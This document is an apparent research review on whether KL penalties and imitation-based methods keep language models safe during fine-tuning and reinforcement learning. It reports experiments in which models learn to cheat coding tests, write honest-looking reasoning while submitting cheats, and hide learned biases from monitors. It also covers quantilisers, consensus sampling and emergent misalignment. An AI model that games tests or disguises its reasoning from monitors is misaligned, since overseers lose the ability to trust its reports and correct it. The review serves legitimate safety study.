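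The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". This is plausible but unmeasured. If they are right, the agent's behaviour was further from that of the people who wrote the data than from that of the model that imitates them. But web text contains plenty of broken transcripts and empty fields, and a page with five blank turns in a row probably does continue with a sixth. The teacher's silence, which the KL penalty failed to prevent, may therefore partly reflect the data rather than the imitator's uncertainty about it.

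The larger gap is between Solomonoff induction and a neural network. Solomonoff induction weights programs by their length, regardless of how long they take to run. "Search for the best policy" is a short program, but a network with a fixed amount of computation per token can't carry out an enormous search, so it can't give the search's result the probability that the theorem requires. Stopping all replies requires no search. The argument therefore seems strongest for crude behaviour such as silence or repetition, and weaker for an elaborate plan that the reference model couldn't work out itself. Cohen and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that Solomonoff induction is just very careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about systems that come closer to it.

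In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter compared the paper's result to adversarial images, where an optimiser finds a tiny change that fools a classifier. The commenter suggested checking whether a high-level summary of the text looks normal too, since a conversation might have a very strange summary even if each token adds little to the KL penalty. Nobody in the discussion had tested this.

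None of this makes imitation dangerous by itself. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity's survival. The leftover probability does little harm if a system merely samples from it, because a behaviour with probability 1 in 22,026 then occurs, on average, once in 22,026 episodes.

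### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference with the pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrator that is still reasonably probable. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

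In the clerk example, both hypotheses predict polite replies to ordinary e-mails, so the imitator answers those without asking the clerk. For the first Finnish e-mail, one hypothesis gives a polite reply a probability of 0%, and the other gives silence 0%. The imitator therefore assigns zero probability to both actions and asks the clerk. When the clerk answers politely, this rules out the hypothesis that gave a polite reply 0%.

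A parameter α sets how improbable a hypothesis must be before the imitator drops it. If w is the prior weight of the hypothesis that describes the demonstrator correctly, that hypothesis survives for ever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it survives, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A smaller reference probability means a larger divergence, so

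KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖demonstrator)

and any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is within 10 nats of the person. This is the closeness that ordinary imitation fails to provide. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

The drawback is that the agent has to ask questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if θ is the probability of asking at each step and |A| is the number of actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12). The agent therefore asks less and less often, but the bound is too loose to predict how much it will ask. With two actions, a true hypothesis whose starting probability w is one in a million, and 99% confidence that this hypothesis survives, the bound is about 5 × 10³¹.

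Their toy example did far better than that. An imitator made recommendations to three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with 531,441 hypotheses about how a human agent chose restaurants. Across 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent 487 times on average, or on about 4% of the steps when a client wanted a recommendation, and no client quit.

Scaling this up to a language model is an open problem. Nobody can list every plausible hypothesis about everyone who writes text, and the proofs assume that one hypothesis in the set is exactly right. Several separately trained models could replace the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every serious possibility. If the models all learned from similar text, they might all assign the silent teacher a probability of 1 in 22,026,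 and taking the minimum across them wouldn't help.

The method also limits what a system can achieve. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that it stops working once someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Curing malaria, for instance, might involve steps that no demonstrator would think of. Cohen and colleagues accept much of this and claim only that the method offers a route to "decently-superhuman performance".

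### Follow-up work on deferring and abstaining

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use the imitator's weakness as a safeguard. Their agent earns rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L. After a new and simple event E, an open-minded agent has to assign a probability of roughly 2 to the power −K(E) to the hypothesis that every later reward will be −L. If L is large enough, the expected value falls below a threshold and the agent hands control to a trusted mentor. They prove that the optimising part never triggers E before a mentor does if L is at least a constant times 2 to the power K(E).

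The required L grows fast with the number of bits needed to describe the event. At 100 bits, L must be around 10³⁰ times the constant, and the paper's limit on the number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L. The agent also can't be computed exactly, avoids good novelties along with bad ones, and might build a successor without the same restrictions.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives an algorithm that runs on existing models. It draws a response from one of k models and tends to accept it only if it is also likely under enough of the others. After R failed attempts, it abstains. The chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average chance for the safest s models, even if nobody knows which models those are.

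A test of consensus sampling used 30 image prompts and three sources, two ordinary and one that hid a credit card number in its pictures. Choosing a source at random would give an unsafe image a third of the time. Consensus sampling gave no unsafe images. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and never abstained with R = 4. However, both ordinary sources were the same model, so they agreed perfectly. Separately trained language models may agree so little on long texts that the algorithm nearly always abstains.

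### Quantilisation

An older proposal, the quantiliser, limits the optimiser instead of changing the imitator. Jessica Taylor's example of the problem, from the abstract of the paper announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is an agent told to make money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser takes the plans that a trusted source might produce, ranks them by proxy reward, and picks one at random from the top fraction q (the best tenth if q = 0.1) instead of always choosing the best plan.

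Quantilization can make no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted source. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's guarantee that, if the proxy leaves out only costs, the expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times what the trusted source would incur. No other strategy has a better worst case when the designers know nothing else about those costs.

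A quantiliser with q = 1/22,026 has a KL divergence of 10 nats from its source, which equals the silent teacher's smaller budget. But it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-trillion plan to at most 2 in 100 million, while a 10-nat KL budget allows 39%. This is because the quantiliser caps the ratio of new to original probability for every plan, while a KL budget limits only the average of that ratio's logarithm.

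The cap applies to each choice separately, and according to a comment under *Explained Simply*, a LessWrong post on quantilisers, a series of choices can add up to something worse. An agent that quantilises each trading day with q = 0.1 could make a particular ten-day pattern 10¹⁰ times as likely. Ranking whole ten-day plans would keep the factor at 10 but make good plans harder to find by sampling.

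The guarantee also fails if the proxy leaves out benefits as well as costs. A few demonstrations with large hidden benefits can make the average look fine while others do hidden damage, and the top share may contain only the damaging ones. Carey proves that in that case only plain imitation has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilisers on three games with flawed rewards, training networks to copy the top fraction q of human demonstrations. The quantilisers beat ordinary reinforcement learning in all three games, because ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaws. Compared with plain imitation, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 was much better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilisers were somewhat worse at Mountain Car and at video pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. A shortage of data may be one reason, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four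 games.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that limiting optimisation is worthwhile, because it weakens an agent's planning everywhere, not just where the reward is wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the more basic question of where a trusted distribution would come from. If it comes from an imitator, a quantiliser multiplies the probability of the imitator's mistakes too. A behaviour that people never show, but that has a 1 in 22,026 chance under the imitator, can reach a probability of 0.45% with q = 0.01 and can become certain with q = 1/22,026.

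## Does staying close to the starting model keep a model aligned?

A KL penalty favours whatever the reference policy already does, so it can keep a model aligned only where the reference is aligned. In fine-tuning experiments, a penalty towards a safe model prevented most of the misbehaviour that otherwise spread from bad training data, but it also blocked the model from learning a harmless skill that contradicted its usual behaviour. The penalty can also preserve the reference's faults. In one set of experiments, it kept a model's written reasoning looking honest while the model cheated.

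### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning language models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm in reply to a question about everyday life.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) tests ways a company that offers fine-tuning could prevent this. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate four sets of subtly harmful answers. Their loss was the usual one plus 0.1 times the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on the same training text. GPT-4o-mini then judged the model's answers to general questions and to new questions from the training domain. The table shows the share of answers it judged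 misaligned.

| Harmful training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Same domain, no penalty | Same domain, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed at least 90% of the misalignment on general questions in all four cases, and incoherent answers became much rarer. Each figure comes from a single run, but a 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern.

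The penalty also weakened the narrow lesson, as the last two columns show. This is useful when the lesson is harmful, but the penalty can weaken harmless lessons too. Kaczér and colleagues wrote algebra exercises that swapped the meanings of the arithmetic signs. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three levels with swapped signs. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. The penalty did no harm on algebra with the usual signs.

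Novelty alone doesn't explain this failure. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the original model scored zero, ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.6%, and fine-tuning with the penalty reached 44.6%. The difference is probably that the original model's predictions were uncertain for Faroese but confident for the meaning of a plus sign. Even so, a penalty coefficient of 0.1 shouldn't prevent learning completely. Suppose the training text always uses a token that has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model. The combined loss is lowest when the trained model gives that token a probability of about 90%, whichever direction of KL the penalty uses. The scaling of the loss or the length of training may therefore have contributed to the failure.

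A different safeguard avoided the trade-off. The researchers mixed in 5% ordinary instruction data, choosing examples to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. This cut general misalignment by 94% on average, and the model still learned both the narrow lessons and the swapped signs. The protection that a KL penalty provides may also be short-lived. Kaczér and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Soligo and colleagues, in which misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty.

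The evidence is less clear for reinforcement learning. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat in coding environments from the company's own training. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They told the models about three ways to fake a passed test, asked them not to use these, and rewarded passing. In most runs the models learned to cheat with or without a KL penalty, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that a penalty didn't stop reward hacking. With one description of the cheats, a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model had a misalignment score of 8.6% without a penalty and 4.4% with β = 0.1. For a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the scores were 4.0% without a penalty and 4.3% with β = 0.02.

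Training without a KL penalty doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned, either. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b without one, in a wide range of coding environments that allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat frequently, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. But both showed at most a trace of new misbehaviour on tests unrelated to cheating, even though both do become broadly misaligned after supervised training on bad examples.

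### Forgetting old abilities and safety training

One partial explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even without a KL penalty. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematics, science questions and tool use, and on a robot-control model learning to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, with success as the only reward. Models trained this way kept almost all their performance on unrelated benchmarks as they improved at the new task. Those trained on supervised examples reached similar skill only by losing older abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

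Shenfeld and colleagues found that the amount of forgetting depended on KL(π₀‖π), the divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. They studied this in a small network trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, where any digit of the right parity counted as a correct answer. Suppose that, for a picture of an even digit, the original network assigns 30% probability to "4", 10% to "8" and 60% to odd digits. The nearest policy that is always right answers "4" 75% of the time and "8" 25% of the time, with a reverse KL, KL(π‖π₀), of 0.92 nats. A policy that always answers "8" is just as accurate, but its reverse KL is 2.3 nats. Reinforcement learning samples from the model's own answers, so it tends to find the nearer solution, while supervised labels can move the model towards the further one.

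A curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this small network and 71% in the language models. When the researchers used the labels nearest to the original network's answers for supervised training, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Distance from the starting model therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a simulation with bell-shaped distributions in which reinforcement learning led to less forgetting when the starting policy had several peaks, but supervised training could lead to less when the policy had only one.

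Training that causes less forgetting can still cause some. For example, the database-query model trained by Li, Zhou and colleagues showed some forgetting on unfamiliar tasks, with or without a reverse KL penalty.

Safety can decline even when the training data is harmless. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at settings ranging from mild to aggressive. The models' safety and helpfulness scores both fell as their per-token KL divergence from the starting model grew.

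*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that RLVR need not have this effect. It proves that the change in safety under a KL penalty depends on how safety and reward vary together in the reference's responses. By the formula for the best policy, the average safety score s changes by

Cov(s, exp(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over those responses. If correct and incorrect answers are equally safe, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same at every β. But suppose the reference passes a hard coding test honestly 1% of the time, passes it by cheating 4% of the time and fails otherwise. With β = 0.1, the best policy cheats 80% of the time. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the reward favours misbehaviour, which is also when designers most need it.

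### Faults in the reference

The penalty discourages departures from the reference model's faults just as it discourages departures from the rest of its behaviour. Suppose the reference flatters the user 90% of the time and gives an honest opinion 10% of the time. The table shows how often the best policy is honest, depending on which behaviour the reward favours.

| β | Honesty earns 0.2 more | Equal rewards | Flattery earns 0.2 more |
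|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 10% | 1.5% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 10% | 0.2% |

A strong KL penalty slows whatever change the reward produces, whether that corrects the model's faults or makes them worse. If the reward doesn't depend on flattery, the model's tendency to flatter stays at its original level. An accuracy check would likewise leave unchanged any bias that doesn't affect which of the model's answers are correct.

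The experimental evidence on faults such as sycophancy or social bias is indirect. The experiment with swapped arithmetic signs is the closest test, because the original model's confident habit was wrong for the task and the penalty preserved it. A false belief held with the same confidence would presumably be just as hard to correct. The Faroese result suggests that a penalty interferes less when the original model merely lacks knowledge.

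### Readable reasoning

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read this text to check for misbehaviour. In RLVR, the reward usually depends only on the final answer, so it gives the model no incentive to keep its reasoning readable.

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) define language drift as the KL divergence from human text to the model's text, and prove that rewarding only correct answers permits unlimited drift. Drift under supervised training has a finite limit because the training pulls the model towards a fixed set of texts. They also cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalising the mixing made the text more readable but hurt performance.

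To test the difference, they trained three small models on GSM8K, with and without human-written solutions to imitate. The version without solutions used DAPO, which has no KL penalty. Other small models then read part of each solution, without seeing the question, and guessed the final answer.

| Model | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, supervised | Readability of RLVR compared with supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
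| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma, 1 billion parameters | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

The last column adds up the difference in the readers' success over the length of the solution. This total changed little when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems before training, and much of what it learned was to stop writing after its answer. Llama and Gemma had to learn new behaviour, and Sullivan and Koller propose that this causes drift. When Llama or Gemma was trained in separate RLVR runs, the resulting models were also worse at following each other's reasoning, so a sister model may not be a reliable monitor.

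However, the supervised models learned from tidy human solutions, which could make their reasoning easier to follow than the original model's. The experiments also don't include RLVR with a KL penalty, so they don't measure how much the penalty would help.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. The proof covers drift in the answers as well as in the reasoning, so the lost reward need not come from keeping the reasoning readable. If people get a question wrong 10% of the time, a model that is never wrong has infinite divergence from them, even if it reasons in perfect English. A model that is wrong once in a million attempts has a divergence of only 1.06 nats. The theorem therefore establishes that some reward is lost but not how much, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge.

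A KL penalty can also make a model's reasoning misleading while leaving it readable. In Golechha, Black and Bloom's coding experiments, models trained with a penalty often wrote about solving the problem properly and then submitted a cheat. A June 2026 follow-up from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) confirmed this with three runs of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model under each condition. In a single comparison with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of responses whose reasoning didn't match their code was about 70% without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. The coefficient was only 0.02, and the penalty made up about 2–3% of the loss.

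The team currently hypothesises that the penalty suppresses the parts of the reasoning that describe a cheat and pulls the text back towards the reference model's usual problem-solving. The team doubts that the models had memorised the three cheats, because Olmo models trained without a penalty learned the same cheats and described them. Suppression is possible when a model can cheat without reasoning about it first, because the reward then gives it no incentive to include the cheat in its reasoning. If a cheat required careful planning, the reward would favour writing the plan down.

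How the penalty enters the loss may also matter. Suppose the reference model plans a cheat 1% of the time and carries out half of those plans, but cheats only once in 10,000 attempts after honest-looking reasoning. A penalty on the whole response would favour openly planned cheating over disguised cheating by about 50 to 1. But the institute's runs applied the penalty token by token, as GRPO does, and this version ignores a token's effect on later penalties. It therefore penalises planning the cheat by 4.6 nats without counting the 8.5 nats by which the plan reduces the penalty on the code. The experiments did not compare these two versions.

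Applying the KL penalty only to the code roughly halved the mismatch. Adding a small penalty for mismatched reasoning (−0.5, compared with a reward of +4 for passing) nearly eliminated it, but training on a monitor's judgements could teach a model to fool that monitor.

### Exploring motives as well as actions

A model can arrive at the same cheat through different reasoning, and the reward reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that reinforcement learning therefore explores motives as well as actions. Motives here are high-level features inside the model that shape its behaviour across many situations, and the term doesn't imply feelings. For example, a model that passes a test through a loophole may treat the task as confusing or treat itself as a cheat. Both interpretations earn the same reward, but they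 could lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The paper also predicts that shaping motives will meet less resistance from training, because it doesn't block any high-reward action.

The paper cites several results in support. Emergent misalignment largely disappears when the training prompts present insecure code as teaching material. "Inoculation prompts", which tell a model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable or expected, can limit its spread even when the model still learns it. Training on correct answers can increase reward hacking if the reasoning before them considers exploits. The paper acknowledges that none of these results cleanly separates motives from actions.

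In the UK AISI follow-up, Olmo models that cheated openly had a misalignment rate about three times as high as those that cheated while their reasoning looked honest. The gap appeared both without a KL penalty and with a KL penalty plus a penalty for mismatched reasoning, so the KL penalty alone can't explain it. But Golechha and colleagues had earlier warned that misalignment may be harder to detect in a model that hides its reasoning, which would produce the same gap.

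Inoculation gives mixed results. Kaczér and colleagues told the 7-billion-parameter model during training that it was "an evil, malicious assistant". Misalignment on general questions then averaged 11.5% over the four datasets, compared with 18.8% without the prompt. But in Golechha and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the most misaligned models on two tests had inoculation prompts. Yudelson and Ivanov did the reverse, telling a model that cheating was a clear sign of misalignment. It cheated less for a while, then returned to its old rate without becoming more misaligned in other ways. An openly bad motive therefore seems not to be enough to spread misbehaviour, since this model and the one that wrote "let's cheat" would otherwise have shown more of it.

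A deeper objection is that a model's written reasons may not be its real ones. A commenter on *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action* distinguishes two claims: that a model's written reasoning affects how it generalises, and that the cause of that reasoning does. Experiments that change the text test only the first claim. In *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers used reinforcement learning to give a 7-billion-parameter model simple biases in loan decisions, such as approving all Canadian applicants. The model followed the biases but rarely mentioned them. A model could also learn to describe good intentions while something else drives its behaviour. *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action* raises this risk too.

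They list KL regularisation as one way to limit drift in motives, but consider it blunt because it also restrains useful changes and a model may find ways round it. In the coding experiments, for example, the text of the misleading reasoning stayed close to the reference while the behaviour changed.

### Which reference, and at which stage?

These findings support using a reference that has already had safety training and that designers have tested for the faults they care about. The model in Kaczér and colleagues' experiments gave misaligned answers to only 0.08% of general questions before fine-tuning, so there was good behaviour to protect. Resetting the reference automatically during training is risky for the same reason. If the current policy has learned to cheat, the penalty will protect the cheating after a reset.

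The case for a KL penalty is strongest when someone fine-tunes a finished model on narrow or untrusted examples. Supervised training on such data can move the model far from its starting point, and the penalty prevented most of the resulting damage. Measuring the divergence on text other than the fine-tuning data may also help. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) measures it on safety prompts, using the original model's whole distribution of responses as the target. A model could then learn new meanings for arithmetic signs without being penalized for each departure from the original model on the task itself.

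A company that releases its weights can't make later users add a penalty. For this case, *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* proposes using RLHF to train a model whose good behaviour survives any later change within a certain KL distance.

The case for a KL penalty is weaker during RLVR on hard new tasks. Sampling from the model's own responses already limits how far it moves, and a strong penalty can hold back the new behaviour that the task requires. If designers use one, the coding experiments support applying it to the final output and leaving the reasoning unpenalised. Designers then need another way to keep the reasoning readable. They also still need to check the environments for loopholes, since the models that described their cheating most openly were also the most misaligned on other tests.
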